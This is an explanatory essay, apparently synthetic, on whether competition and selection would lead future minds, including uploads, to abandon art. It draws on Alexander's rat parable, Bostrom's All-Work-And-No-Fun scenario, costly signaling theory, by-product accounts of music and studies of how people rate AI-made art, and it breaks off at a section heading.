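# Would Descendants Shaped by Competition Give Up Art and Beauty?

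## What does it mean to say that competing descendants would give up art?

People make music, pictures and stories, and they enjoy beautiful things, whether natural or made by people. Evolutionary biologists and anthropologists trace both to the conditions in which human ancestors lived, though they disagree about how. Those conditions may not last, and a few philosophers and economists who write about the distant future have asked whether minds competing under other conditions would still make or enjoy art, and whether it would matter if they did not.

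The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this worry with a parable in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). A few rats arrive on an untouched island full of edible plants and spend some of their spare time composing great works of art. Each rat has a dozen offspring, each of those has a dozen more, and within a couple of generations the island holds ten thousand rats, the most it can feed. From then on, some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art and uses the time to look for food, so slightly fewer of its members die than of the other rats. Over the generations, art disappears from the island, and any sect that tries to bring it back dies out.

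The rats in the story lose art through compound growth, without any of them deciding that it is worthless. Suppose that one rat in a hundred belongs to the foraging sect, and that foragers leave 5% more surviving offspring than artists do. The ratio of foragers to artists then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so after *t* generations it is (1/99) × 1.05^*t*. It passes 99 to 1 after about 190 generations. With an advantage of only 1%, the same change takes about 920 generations. A smaller advantage slows the process but leads to the same result, provided that the advantage lasts and nothing replenishes the artists.

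The parable assumes that art takes up the rats' foraging time and brings no benefit in return, such as mates, allies or sharper wits. It also assumes that the island is full, since on a half-empty one the artists would lose nothing by composing. Alexander concedes that real evolution is less harsh than the parable, and a reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, criticizes the essay for assuming wholly selfish behavior. Within the parable, though, unselfishness doesn't protect the rats. If one sect limits itself to two offspring per couple to ease the crowding, the others outbreed it, just as they outbreed the artists.

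Ten years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar possibility for humanity's successors in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People enjoy things such as humor, love, art, dancing, philosophy and sport for their own sake, and the inclination to do them was adaptive in the human past. Bostrom asks what reason there is to be confident that it will stay adaptive. Perhaps the fittest future agents will do nothing except hard, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure." He calls this scenario All-Work-And-No-Fun. The workers may be conscious, but their lives contain little of what makes life worth living. They outcompete what Bostrom calls "eudaemonic agents," which are conscious and still do some things for their own sake.

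Many of the competitors Bostrom describes are uploads, minds that run as software after a machine has scanned a brain in fine detail. "Descendants" therefore means whatever minds succeed present humans, whether biological, uploaded or artificial. "Selection" is likewise used broadly, for the process by which types that copy themselves or gain resources faster make up a growing share of a population. Bostrom counts the duplication of uploads and the spread of forms of organization as reproductive success, alongside ordinary births.

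In Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) the argument appears in miniature. Agents who spend part of their resources on "hobbies" are at a disadvantage against agents who do not. Bostrom raises the obvious puzzle himself. If play is a waste, how did it evolve in humans and other primates? Presumably because it paid. The danger he sees is that whatever pays in the future may be nothing that people now value. (Whether a costly activity must vanish under competition, or may survive in a corner, is a further matter.)

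### Tastes left over from other conditions

The scenario rests on Bostrom's claim that human nature is in "an evolutionary disequilibrium," meaning that the dispositions people evolved do not maximize their reproduction in the world they now live in. In his example, a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and a woman with the same aim would donate eggs, but hardly anyone does either. Couples in rich countries also often have far fewer children than they could support. People evolved to want sex and to want to rear children, but neither is a desire for reproductive success itself.

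Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, the gap between how many children people have and how many they could raise would probably close. People might evolve a direct wish for offspring or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural change might close the gap sooner. Among the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, the average woman has nine children.

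Slow breeding helps keep the gap open. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would need no childhood. Bostrom estimates that such a population could double in days or less, and no economy could grow that fast. Even if a civilization expanded in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, while unchecked copying would grow exponentially and eventually overtake them. Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that unchecked population growth must push average income toward subsistence. That would happen to the uploads, leaving them in the same position as rats on a full island.

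Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that recent history is a poor guide here, because technology has changed too quickly for the practices best suited to one stage to displace their rivals before the next stage arrived. If technological change slowed down or stopped, selection would have time to make the best-suited practices dominant.

The disequilibrium implies less about art than it may seem to. Art is older than the disequilibrium, since, as Bostrom notes, people in the Pleistocene already did many apparently useless things while living in the conditions that had shaped them. (One explanation he considers is that flamboyant displays advertised qualities that others could not observe directly.) But because a taste can outlast the conditions in which it was useful, people's love of art today is weak evidence that loving art would give their descendants an advantage.

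Bostrom offers All-Work-And-No-Fun as a possibility, and writes that his paper "will not claim that this is what will happen." He uses it to challenge what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution's record so far, from simple replicators to conscious and reasoning animals, gives good grounds for expecting more improvement. That record may owe much to luck. Observers can find themselves only on planets where evolution produced observers, so they would look back on a history of success even if life had failed on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Even if progress so far was inevitable, the trend could still reverse. A single coherent account of how competition might destroy what people value is enough to lower confidence in the Panglossian view, but it does not make that outcome likely, and Bostrom assigns it no probability.

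Bostrom was just as guarded a decade later. A passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), reposted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), considers uploaded workers whose owners give them whatever mood yields the most output. That mood might be sullen anxiety or joyful eagerness. If it is joyful eagerness, he says, the age of such workers "could be quite paradisiacal."

### Beauty, and caring about it for its own sake

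Aesthetic value is the value something has for being beautiful, moving or otherwise rewarding to attend to, apart from its usefulness. Sunsets and symphonies both have it, so a world without art would still have beautiful things. Aesthetic capacity is the ability to find things beautiful or moving and to care about them for that reason.

Philosophers disagree about what makes aesthetic value a value. The prevailing answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), is hedonism, which holds that beautiful things are valuable because they give pleasure to those who experience them. Critics hold that beautiful things please people because they are already valuable. They argue that *Middlemarch* is a better book than *The Da Vinci Code*, even though most readers apparently enjoy it less. Hedonists reply that what counts is the pleasure of a reader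 who experiences both books correctly and completely. The critics ask why such a reader would enjoy *Middlemarch* more, if not because she recognizes that it is better.

The other relevant distinction is between final value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a chain of questions about why it is good to help people in need. The first answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answer has to be that something is simply good, without deriving its value from anything else. The same entry reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of such goods, which includes beauty "in objects contemplated" and aesthetic experience.

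Many writers call this kind of value "intrinsic," but Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing two distinctions. One is between final goods, which are valued as ends, and instrumental goods, which are valued as means. The other is whether a thing's goodness is intrinsic, lying in the thing itself, or comes from elsewhere. A woman may treasure her dead grandmother's clumsy watercolor for its own sake, even though its value to her depends entirely on who painted it.

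An object can also have both final and instrumental value. A lullaby may be lovely and also put the baby to sleep. Immanuel Kant held that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning that judging a thing beautiful produces no desire to do anything in particular. Such a pleasure can still have a biological function. Parents love their children for the children's own sake, and that love keeps the children alive. Selection acts on the effects of caring, which are distinct from what the agent cares about.

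### Three ways to lose art

"Giving up art" can mean that descendants stop making it, as the rats do. This loss may be reversible. Alexander imagines that some of the rats, after abandoning art, are blown by chance to a new and empty island, where they have room to create masterpieces again. They had kept the ability through generations that made no art. Hard times are enough to cause this kind of loss.

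Descendants might instead lose the ability to enjoy art, even with plenty of it around them. A museum's curators might be able to date every canvas and identify every pigment without ever having been moved by a painting. This could happen if pleasure and pain disappeared, a possibility Bostrom mentions because a reward system built on feeling may not be the most effective way to motivate a complex artificial agent. In a companion scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, competing uploads hand over one mental function after another to specialized modules until no consciousness or aesthetic capacity remains. The paintings in the museum might keep their value in some sense, though nobody would get anything from them. Critics of hedonism can easily accept this, and even the hedonist Monroe Beardsley located aesthetic value in an object's capacity to gratify, which a painting could retain in an empty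 building.

Art and the enjoyment of it could also continue without anyone valuing either except as a means. Bostrom's uploaded workers may do their jobs in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon, since virtual surroundings can be fairly cheap. Suppose their owners supply the view only because it raises output, and would replace it with a gray wall if that raised output more. If the workers love the view for itself, someone still cares about beauty in the full sense. The loss is complete only if the workers, too, value the view just as a pleasant aid to getting the job done, as an office worker might value coffee.

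This last loss, of final value, occurs when agents stop caring about beauty for its own sake, whatever originally caused them to care. Human song may have spread because it helped singers find mates or allies, but most singers plainly do not sing as a means to those ends.

Evidence of one of these losses may not be evidence of another. If a famine stops a village's musicians from playing, that does not show that the villagers can no longer enjoy music. Similarly, the trade in advertising jingles can boom even if nobody loves them.

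### What would happen, and whether it would be bad

The subject raises two questions. The first is whether selection would remove art, or the capacity to value beauty, from the minds that come after us. This is a causal question, and biology, anthropology and economics bear on it. The second is whether the disappearance of art would be a loss, and whether people today would still consider it one once they understood where their love of beauty came from. This is a question of judgment that belongs to ethics and aesthetics.

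Explaining why something won a competition doesn't show that it deserved to win. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that killed every mammal. It would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory would not be a good thing. Assadi's definition also separates the question of cause from the question of value. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he adds that such a future might still be worth choosing.

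His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. No one had chosen this outcome, and early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race." A person could accept all this and still be glad of farming because cathedrals and symphony orchestras would not exist without it. She would agree with Diamond about what competition did, but not about whether to regret it.

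## If art is a costly signal, would future minds still need it?

Art dies out on Alexander's island because the rats get nothing in return for it. Many evolutionary theorists think human artists did get something in return. Making art may have given other people evidence of qualities they could not see directly, such as health, intelligence or wealth. Such a display is called a costly signal. It is reliable because those who lack the quality would lose more than they gained by producing it. If art is a costly signal, its future depends on whether later minds still need to show hidden qualities, and on whether art is still a good way to show them.

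### From the peacock's tail to the handicap principle

Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the sight of a peacock's tail made him sick. The tail takes energy to grow and makes the bird easier for predators to catch, so natural selection should have removed it. He explained it by sexual selection, in which an ornament can spread even if it shortens its owner's life, as long as it wins him enough extra matings. Darwin thought female birds had a taste for beauty, and he suspected that the human passion for ornament was also connected to choosing mates.

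Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it was too harsh to leave room for such tastes. Catherine Wilson's *Another Darwinian Aesthetics* (2016) retells his analogy of a young man who curls his hair and trims his whiskers before he goes courting, which pleases the young woman but isn't why she chooses him.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *Aesthetic fitness* (2001), quotes the scholar Ernst Grosse, who reasoned in 1897 that if art were purposeless, natural selection would long ago have rejected peoples who "wasted their force" on it. His argument applies the parable of the rats to the human past. Since art flourishes everywhere, either it had some use or selection against it was weaker than Grosse supposed.

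In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a male's huge tail attracts females because it is a burden. Weak males would gain by appearing strong, so females need a sign of strength that is hard to fake. Surviving with a huge tail is a test of strength, and Zahavi concluded that signals must be costly to be reliable. He called this the handicap principle and eventually applied it to all communication, including art.

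Most biologists were at first unconvinced by Zahavi's idea, as Penn and Számadó recount in *The Handicap Principle* (2019). A female who picks a burdened male passes the burden on to her sons, and in three early mathematical models Zahavi's mechanism did not work. Richard Dawkins objected that by the same logic, selection should favor males with one leg and one eye. In 1977 Zahavi suggested a different mechanism, in which each male adjusts his display to his own condition, and a display of a given size burdens a strong male less than a weak one.

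Alan Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) supported this idea mathematically. Grafen proved that under fairly general conditions there is a stable state in which males signal their quality honestly and no individual gains by changing strategy alone. He declared Zahavi vindicated, and John Maynard Smith, one of Zahavi's leading critics, apologized to him at a meeting of the Royal Society. The economist Michael Spence had already developed a nearly identical model of job applicants. In his model, a degree can be good evidence of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful, provided that studying is easier for able people.

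### A worked example

Suppose that a reputation for high quality is worth 10 units to an agent, because others will then hire it, ally with it or mate with it. The agent can try to earn that reputation by giving a concert. This takes effort equivalent to losing 4 units for a high-quality agent and 14 for a low-quality agent, which needs far more practice to play equally well. A high-quality agent would gain 10 − 4 = 6 by performing and a low-quality agent would end up with 10 − 14 = −4, so only high-quality agents perform. Listeners who assume that every performer is high-quality are therefore right, and nobody has a reason to behave differently.

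If the model also includes an inspector who charges 1 and always reports the truth, a high-quality agent that pays for an audit keeps 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 6 it got from performing. A low-quality agent doesn't pay for an audit, because the audit would only confirm its low quality. A high-quality agent that both performs and gets audited keeps only 5. The concert would still convince an audience, but an audit would do the same and leave the agent with 3 more.

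That difference compounds under competition. Suppose high-quality agents copy themselves in proportion to what they have left. The ratio of those that use audits to those that perform then grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation, so audit users can go from 1% to 99% of the group in 23 generations. As long as the audit conveys everything the concert did, the concerts stop whenever the audit costs less than 4.

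### Does an honest signal have to be wasteful?

Penn and Számadó argue that biologists were wrong to read Grafen's model as support for the handicap principle. In the example, honesty depends on the concert costing a high-quality agent less than 10 and a low-quality agent more than 10. The high-quality agent's cost of 4 could be 0, or even −2 if performing brought some separate benefit, and the listeners could still trust what they heard. If the concert cost everyone 4, everyone would perform and the listeners would learn nothing, and if it cost everyone 14, nobody would perform. The cost of cheating deters low-quality agents, and waste by honest performers adds nothing to that deterrence. Honest males in Grafen's model do bear a cost for their displays, but Penn and Számadó trace this to an added assumption that the worst males' signals cost nothing.

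In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) proved for a broad class of models that the cost to honest signalers can take any value, even a negative one, without making honest signalling less stable. Számadó, Zachar and Penn made the same argument again in *A general signalling theory* (2025).

People behave much as this analysis predicts, at least in the lab. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which a computer secretly assigned each signaler high or low quality. Signalers earned 1,200 forints by winning over a receiver, while receivers did well only by picking high-quality signalers. In one set of conditions, switching from the weak signal to the strong one cost low-quality players 1,500 forints and high-quality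 players 200. In the others, the switch cost both types the same amount, or nothing. The experiment also varied whether high-quality players paid 100 forints to send the strong signal, sent it free or received 100 forints for sending it. The difference between the two types' switching costs affected honesty far more than the price honest players paid. Signals were highly reliable even when honest players made money by sending them.

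Part of the remaining dispute is about words. In *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, Fromhage (2022) agrees that Zahavi used "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some of them incompatible with Darwinian logic. In a 2018 paper with Biernaskie and Perry, Grafen argued that costly handicaps and effectively cost-free signals follow from the same general theory and differ in how the traits began.

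The correction matters for the future of art because it removes one reason to think art must be a burden. An audit that costs 1 is a better choice than a concert that costs 4, but not than one that costs an able musician nothing. If musical practice also trained a skill the musician needed anyway, the net cost of a concert might fall below 1, and the concerts would continue. Enjoyment would not have the same effect, because hours at the piano still leave an agent less time to earn the resources for its next copy.

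### Art as evidence about the artist

The best-known application of signaling theory to art is Miller's. He argues that the human capacity for art evolved, like the peacock's tail, to advertise fitness to potential mates, and that aesthetic judgment evolved to assess that fitness from the art. Art suits this purpose because it is hard to make without health, energy, coordination, intelligence and spare time, so a harmful mutation or a bout of illness is likely to show in the work.

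His main evidence from animals is the bowerbird. Male bowerbirds in New Guinea and Australia build elaborate structures called bowers, decorate them with berries, shells and flowers, and replace the flowers when they fade. The golden bowerbird, which is nine inches long, builds a gazebo-like bower up to nine feet high. Females tour the bowers and mate with the best builders, some of whom mate with ten females in a day. The bower has no other use, since the female builds her own nest elsewhere and raises the chicks alone. In a comparison of ten bowerbird species with four related or similar birds, bower complexity and relative brain size had a correlation of about 0.8.

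For humans, Miller points to what people have found beautiful. Before machines, symmetry, smooth surfaces and exactly repeated patterns were hard to produce and easy to check, and people admired them almost everywhere. They also admired accurate likenesses until photography made likenesses cheap. The theory doesn't require artists to be thinking about sex, since evolution, as Miller puts it, "kept track for us" of which artworks led to offspring. (Whether such an origin would discredit art is a separate question.)

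All this shows that mate choice *can* produce something like art, but not that it produced human art. Miller lists 34 predictions that others could test to settle the matter. For instance, artistic ability should correlate with health and intelligence, hunger should impair artistic ability more than ordinary survival skills, and gifted artists should have more children where there is no contraception.

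The archaeologist Larissa Mendoza Straffon, in *The Peacock Fallacy* (2021), thinks the evidence so far goes against the idea that art evolved to advertise good genes. No one has shown that people who make good art have better genes. Peacocks and male bowerbirds contribute little to their young beyond sperm, so females have good reason to look for good genes. Human fathers usually help to raise their children, and in most studies people seem to choose partners for direct benefits such as resources, protection and care. In one study of hunter-gatherers, good hunters had more children than other men, but those children were not much more likely to survive, which counts against the idea that hunting advertises good genes. Researchers who tried to show that people find creative partners attractive found instead that people were attracted to artistic success, which the researchers had measured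 as social status. Even the peacock is a doubtful precedent, since a long-running Japanese study found no sign that peahens choose mates by their tails.

Mendoza Straffon still regards art as a signal, and possibly a costly one, but she prefers an older account of what it signals. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that rich people spend conspicuously on useless things because the expense proves their wealth and wins them esteem. Art can likewise show the skill, industry, education, taste or money of whoever makes or buys it. The resulting prestige brings allies, resources and sometimes mates.

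Mendoza Straffon's argument is more convincing, mainly because the link between art and genetic quality is the part of Miller's theory that most needs evidence and has the least. Art would also be more likely to survive if she is right, because uploads would have no use for good genes in a mate but might still compete for prestige.

### Tastes that indicate nothing

An older theory rivals both accounts and holds that ornament may carry no information at all. The geneticist Ronald Fisher asked what would happen if some females came to prefer slightly longer tails, for whatever reason. Their sons would tend to inherit the long tails and their daughters the preference. As the preference spread, long-tailed sons would find more mates, so a female would benefit from sharing the preference simply because other females had it. Tails would lengthen until the danger to survival outweighed the gain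 in matings. The ornithologist Richard Prum has revived this view, arguing that much of the beauty in nature evolved merely because animals liked it.

Wilson sides with Prum, and with the ornithologist Nancy Burley, against Miller. Some of her evidence concerns tastes for ornaments that a species does not have. Female mannikins, small birds with drab plumage in both sexes, preferred males to which experimenters had added a red feather. Since the species has no such feather, it could hardly have been an established sign of health. Miller, however, cites studies of songbirds in which males with larger repertoires had healthier and longer-lived offspring. Penn and Számadó point out that the two processes can operate together, and an ornament may owe something to each.

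The difference matters once the qualities that art signals become easy to check directly. A medical report could replace a concert for someone who goes to judge the musician's health, but not for someone who goes because the music is lovely. So if human tastes are arbitrary in Fisher's sense, better ways to check those qualities don't threaten art.

But arbitrary tastes are vulnerable in another way. In Fisher's process, a female benefits from sharing the majority's taste because her sons are more likely to attract mates. Minds that reproduce by copying don't need to attract mates, so they would get no such benefit. An upload employer who hired a more charming worker over a faster one would lose money. Such a taste could last a long time in a rich and sheltered population, but competition would gradually weaken it.

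### Bostrom's doubts about display

Bostrom considers the hope that art might survive as a signal even if it had no other use. He admits that this is hard to rule out, since flamboyant display is so common among animals and people, but he gives three reasons for doubting it.

He notes first that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, while technologically mature beings may reproduce without sex. An upload, for example, can copy itself without attracting a mate. The best reply is that copies need hardware and income, so employers, investors and allies would still choose which minds multiply. In a video essay, Tim Tyler describes mate choice as one case of intelligent agents setting the criteria that guide evolution, and he expects to see much more of this in the future. If Mendoza Straffon is right that art conveys prestige, art would still have other audiences when there are no mates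 to attract.

Copying does weaken the reply in a way that Bostrom doesn't discuss. A thousand fresh copies of one mind all have the same abilities, so a concert by one of them is evidence about the other 999. Musicians today have to audition separately, but the copies might need only one performance to show what all of them can do.

Easier verification is the more serious threat. Professional lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to designer suits and Rolex watches, and Bostrom imagines future auditing firms that could inspect a client directly and certify its claims about itself. The certificate would be as hard to fake as a flamboyant display, but an honest client would need far fewer resources to provide it. Számadó and Zachar's group also assume in their models that signals are unnecessary where receivers can assess quality directly.

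However, an audit can cover only what someone knows how to measure. An inspector can confirm a bank balance in a minute, but the natural evidence that a mind is inventive is something it has invented. Suppose an agent's reputation is worth 10 units, and an audit that costs 1 unit can establish its health and wealth, which account for 6 of the 10. The agent nets 5 units if it relies on the audit and 6 if it gives the concert, so it keeps performing. In this example, the audit would have to cover more than 7 of the 10 units before the agent did better by giving up the concert.

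How much protection this gives depends on how readable minds become. Imagination, loyalty and judgment are hard to certify in humans because nobody can observe them directly. An upload is software, so it could be easier to inspect. Bostrom suggests elsewhere in the same paper that advanced beings might use mind-scanning to verify one another's commitments, and a scan that could read loyalty might also read imagination. An evaluator could also run a copy of the candidate on a sample of the actual work, which would be a better test than a work of art. Some qualities may remain unreadable, but it would be rash to assume that they will be the ones art displays.

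Bostrom still worries that future minds might keep signaling, but in ways not worth keeping. He cites the potlatches of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs destroyed vast amounts of their own property. He also doubts that fashion or macho posturing makes life better in itself. Miller's theory supports this worry. In a passage from *The Mating Mind* (2000), reposted as *An Infinite Variety of Waste* (2019), Miller writes that the cost of a sexual ornament can take "almost any form," including a weakened immune system or a greater risk of attack by predators.

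A signal has to reach an audience, which limits the forms it can take. Mendoza Straffon observes that an effective signal must be easy to detect, to tell apart from others and to remember, and that contrast, pattern, repetition, novelty and exaggeration all help. These features also appear on many lists of what makes something art. This gives us some reason to expect future displays to be patterned and striking, at least if the audience perceives things roughly as humans do. But a bonfire of blankets is striking too, so this argument doesn't show that the displays would be art.

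In discussing Veblen, Penn and Számadó ask why rich people don't show off by buying *useful* things that the poor can't afford. Their question further weakens the case for art. Suppose a high-quality agent can prove its quality by solving a hard engineering problem. The work costs it 4, as the concert did, but produces a solution worth 3. The net cost is 1, so the engineer does as well as an agent that pays for an audit and better than the musician. Hard competition would favor such displays over potlatches and poems, so a world full of costly signals might have very little music even if it had a great deal of difficult mathematics.

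### When impressive pictures become cheap

Image generators offer a partial test of how far people's appreciation of art depends on what it shows about the maker's skill. In the worked example, suppose a machine lets a low-quality agent produce a fine picture for 2 instead of 14. That agent now gains 8 by showing the picture, so everyone shows one, and viewers can no longer use pictures to tell high-quality agents from low-quality ones. If people like pictures because of what they can learn from them about the maker, they should like a picture less when they find out that it took no skill.

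Human and AI art have become hard to tell apart. According to *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026), observers struggled to distinguish machine-made poems from human ones, though another group found that people could still spot AI-made art somewhat more often than chance. Researchers can therefore label comparable pictures "human" or "AI" and see what effect the label has.

In *Where does the bias begin?* (2026), participants under heavy mental load rated pictures labeled as human-made only slightly higher than pictures labeled as AI-made, at 5.39 versus 5.27 on average. The gap was about four times as large when they had attention to spare, because their ratings of the "AI" pictures fell. So the label affected ratings more when people could think about it, which is roughly what one would expect if part of the enjoyment comes from an inference about the maker.

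It is a modest part, however, since even four times that gap is only about half a point on ratings of around 5. Participants' preference for figurative over abstract pictures was at least that large, at 0.54. Being told that nobody had painted the pictures evidently left most of participants' liking for them intact.

Even this modest effect may have little to do with signaling. People resent AI-made art for other reasons, such as the use of artists' work without permission and the loss of artists' jobs. Studies that vary the effort behind human art avoid this problem. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), a review, reports that viewers rate a work higher for liking, quality and value when they believe the artist spent more time and effort on it. But the review's explanation is that people use effort as a rough guide to a work's quality when they find it hard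 to judge. Miller's theory requires them to draw a conclusion about the artist instead.

The participants in these experiments were also present-day humans with inherited tastes, and nobody's survival depended on the ratings. The results suggest that appreciation today depends slightly on believing in a skilled maker. They can't show what would happen to such tastes over many generations in which viewers learned nothing useful from admiring a picture.

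If pictures become cheap, buyers may also want proof of how they were made. A reliable certificate that a person painted a picture by hand would restore the picture's value as evidence of skill. Such a certificate is a form of audit, but it would keep the display going, whereas in Bostrom's argument auditing makes the display unnecessary. It is unclear whether many buyers would pay for the certificate.

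The philosopher Chris Bertram, in *A note on the threat to art from AI* (2026), doubts that enough people care who made a work to sustain human artists. He was at first comforted that people value *The Starry Night* as the product of van Gogh's struggle and intention, which no machine can supply. But people who buy a lamp or a rug at IKEA mostly want something attractive and affordable, and don't care who designed it. If AI takes over that trade, thousands of designers and illustrators will lose their livelihoods. Bertram thinks great artists will suffer too, because they emerge from a community of teachers, critics, dealers and less successful colleagues, and art schools can't survive on a few geniuses. Fewer and fewer people could then learn to make rugs and lamps, even if homes were full of attractive ones.

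## If art is a side effect of other abilities, would selection remove it?

Signaling theories hold that art spread because audiences learned something about the artist from it. But making art may never have helped anyone survive or reproduce, and people may make and enjoy it only because of abilities that evolved for other reasons. Biologists call such a trait a by-product. Killin (2021), in *Evolutionary aesthetics*, lists by-products alongside adaptations and purely cultural products as possible explanations of art. Since a by-product never had a function that new conditions could make obsolete, whether it lasts depends on how much it reduces survival and reproduction and how closely it is tied to useful abilities.

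### Spandrels and cheesecake

The standard example of a by-product comes from Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The great dome of St. Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and wherever two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that any dome built on rounded arches will have spandrels. In St. Mark's, each of the four contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher, and the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin accused their fellow biologists of a similar mistake, dividing animals into separate traits and inventing a use for each one. They argued that organisms develop as wholes, so selection for one feature can bring others along with it.

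One of their examples is a decorative pattern, the chevrons on clam shells. In some clams the chevrons are hidden, because the clams live buried in sediment or because a thick outer layer covers the colors. The pattern probably comes from the way the shell grows. It serves as camouflage in one species that lives on the branches of other animals, but most species seem to get no benefit from it.

Queller (1995) calls the spandrels essay a polemic and a "rhetorical masterpiece," and thinks other biologists have effectively answered its arguments. Still, few biologists doubt that by-products exist, and the disagreement is over how common and important they are.

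William James wrote in 1890 that music had entered the mind "by the back stairs," and the psychologist Steven Pinker revived this view in the 1990s with a comparison to food. People evolved circuits that gave them a little enjoyment from ripe fruit, the fats in nuts and meat, and fresh water. They did not evolve a taste for strawberry cheesecake, but they enjoy it because it delivers much larger doses of these sensations than anything in nature. Pinker calls cheesecake a pleasure technology and suggests that art may be another.

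Pinker names several sensitivities that the technology of music exploits, each of which evolved for reasons unconnected with music. Melodies resemble the rise and fall of speech. Harmonic sounds are easy to pick out from background noise, which is how a listener identifies a single source. Some passages recall human cries, or sounds such as thunder that once helped people judge whether a place was safe. Musical rhythms resemble those of walking and running.

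If Pinker is right, art could put a competitor at a disadvantage. Pleasure normally steers animals toward things that help them, and he describes visual art as a way to defeat the "locks" that keep them from getting the pleasure without the benefit. A person who spends the evening looking at paintings of fruit trees gets some of the pleasure of being in a fertile valley without getting any food.

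### Music as an invention

In *Music, biological evolution, and the brain* (2010), the neuroscientist Aniruddh Patel agreed with Pinker that people invented music using brain functions that already existed. Music is universal, and archaeologists have found bone flutes about 40,000 years old, but this is weak evidence of selection. The control of fire is also ancient and universal, and hardly anyone thinks that people evolved an instinct for lighting fires. Specialized brain regions and genetic influences are no better as evidence. Literate people have brain regions that specialize in written characters, and some reading disorders are partly genetic, yet reading is only about six thousand years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved for it.

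Patel explains the ability to keep time to a beat as a side effect of learning to imitate complex sounds, which humans and parrots both do. Such imitation requires close links between hearing and movement, and those links also make it possible to follow a beat, even though ordinary speech doesn't have a steady one. A cockatoo named Snowball bobbed his head to music at several different tempos, and parrots aren't known to do anything similar in the wild. Macaques, however, couldn't learn to tap in time with a metronome even after training four hours a day, six days a week, for more than a year.

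Patel disagrees with Pinker's claim that music is biologically useless. He calls music a "transformative technology of the mind," an invention that, like reading, changes the brains of those who take it up, and he argues that regular musical activity has lasting effects on language and attention. But he thinks people take up music because they like its emotional power and find it helpful in rituals and for remembering things, not for the sake of those effects.

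Patel has since moved away from the view that music is purely an invention. In *Vocal learning as a preadaptation for the evolution of human beat perception* (2021), he proposes that beat-keeping began as a by-product and that selection then improved it. Snowball keeps time only in short bouts, typically about 16 head bobs, while human adults can dance in time for much longer. Early humans who stayed in time together for longer may have cooperated better afterward, which would have favored genes for sustained beat-keeping. In *The "coordination conjecture" as an alternative to Patel's fortuitous enhancement hypothesis* (2024), Hickok agrees that beat-keeping is a by-product in parrots but leaves open whether selection has refined it in humans. By the time of a talk covered in The Chautauquan Daily's *Through lenses of evolution, neurology, Tufts scholar Ani Patel* (2024), Patel thought the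 evidence pointed to people being "inherently musical by nature."

The two sides partly agree. The music researcher Henkjan Honing, whom Nautilus' *Did Music Give Rise to Language* presents as a direct opponent of Pinker, also thinks that musicality probably arose by combining older systems for perception, movement and emotion. They disagree about whether selection acted on the combination afterward. If it did, a forecast that treats music as a by-product applies to only part of music.

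### When a by-product survives

A by-product can survive competition if it costs very little, or if losing it would mean losing something useful.

If art is a side effect, it may have to do very little harm to reproduction to persist. Chance as well as selection affects which genes spread, and Gould and Lewontin note that harmful genes commonly take over a population of size *N* when they reduce reproductive success by about 1/*N* or less. For a breeding population of 10,000, that is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year if offspring fall in proportion to lost working time. Most people spend far more time than that on music, though a capacity for music that its owner seldom used might do less harm. In a population of ten billion uploads, the limit would be about three milliseconds a year.

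Ordinary evolution also often fails to remove small burdens. A new mutation with an advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of becoming established. If a love of music reduced reproduction by 0.1%, a mutation that removed it would die out about 998 times in 1,000. But an engineer who knew what to remove could make the same change in a thousand separate lineages, and the chance that it would become established in at least one is about 86%.

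The circuits for enjoying art may use little energy, but people spend many hours on art that they could spend on other things. An engineer could reduce those hours without changing the circuits by strengthening Pinker's "locks," for example by making listeners tire of a song after one hearing. The edited minds would still be able to enjoy music but would hardly ever do so.

The love of art might still survive if it can't be separated from something a competitor needs. Gould and Lewontin observe that if selection could break any correlation between traits, it would hardly matter that organisms develop as wholes. In animals it often can't, because a change early in development disturbs later stages. But an upload doesn't grow from an embryo, so an engineer could change the finished mind, test the result and restore a backup if it failed.

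### Minds in pieces

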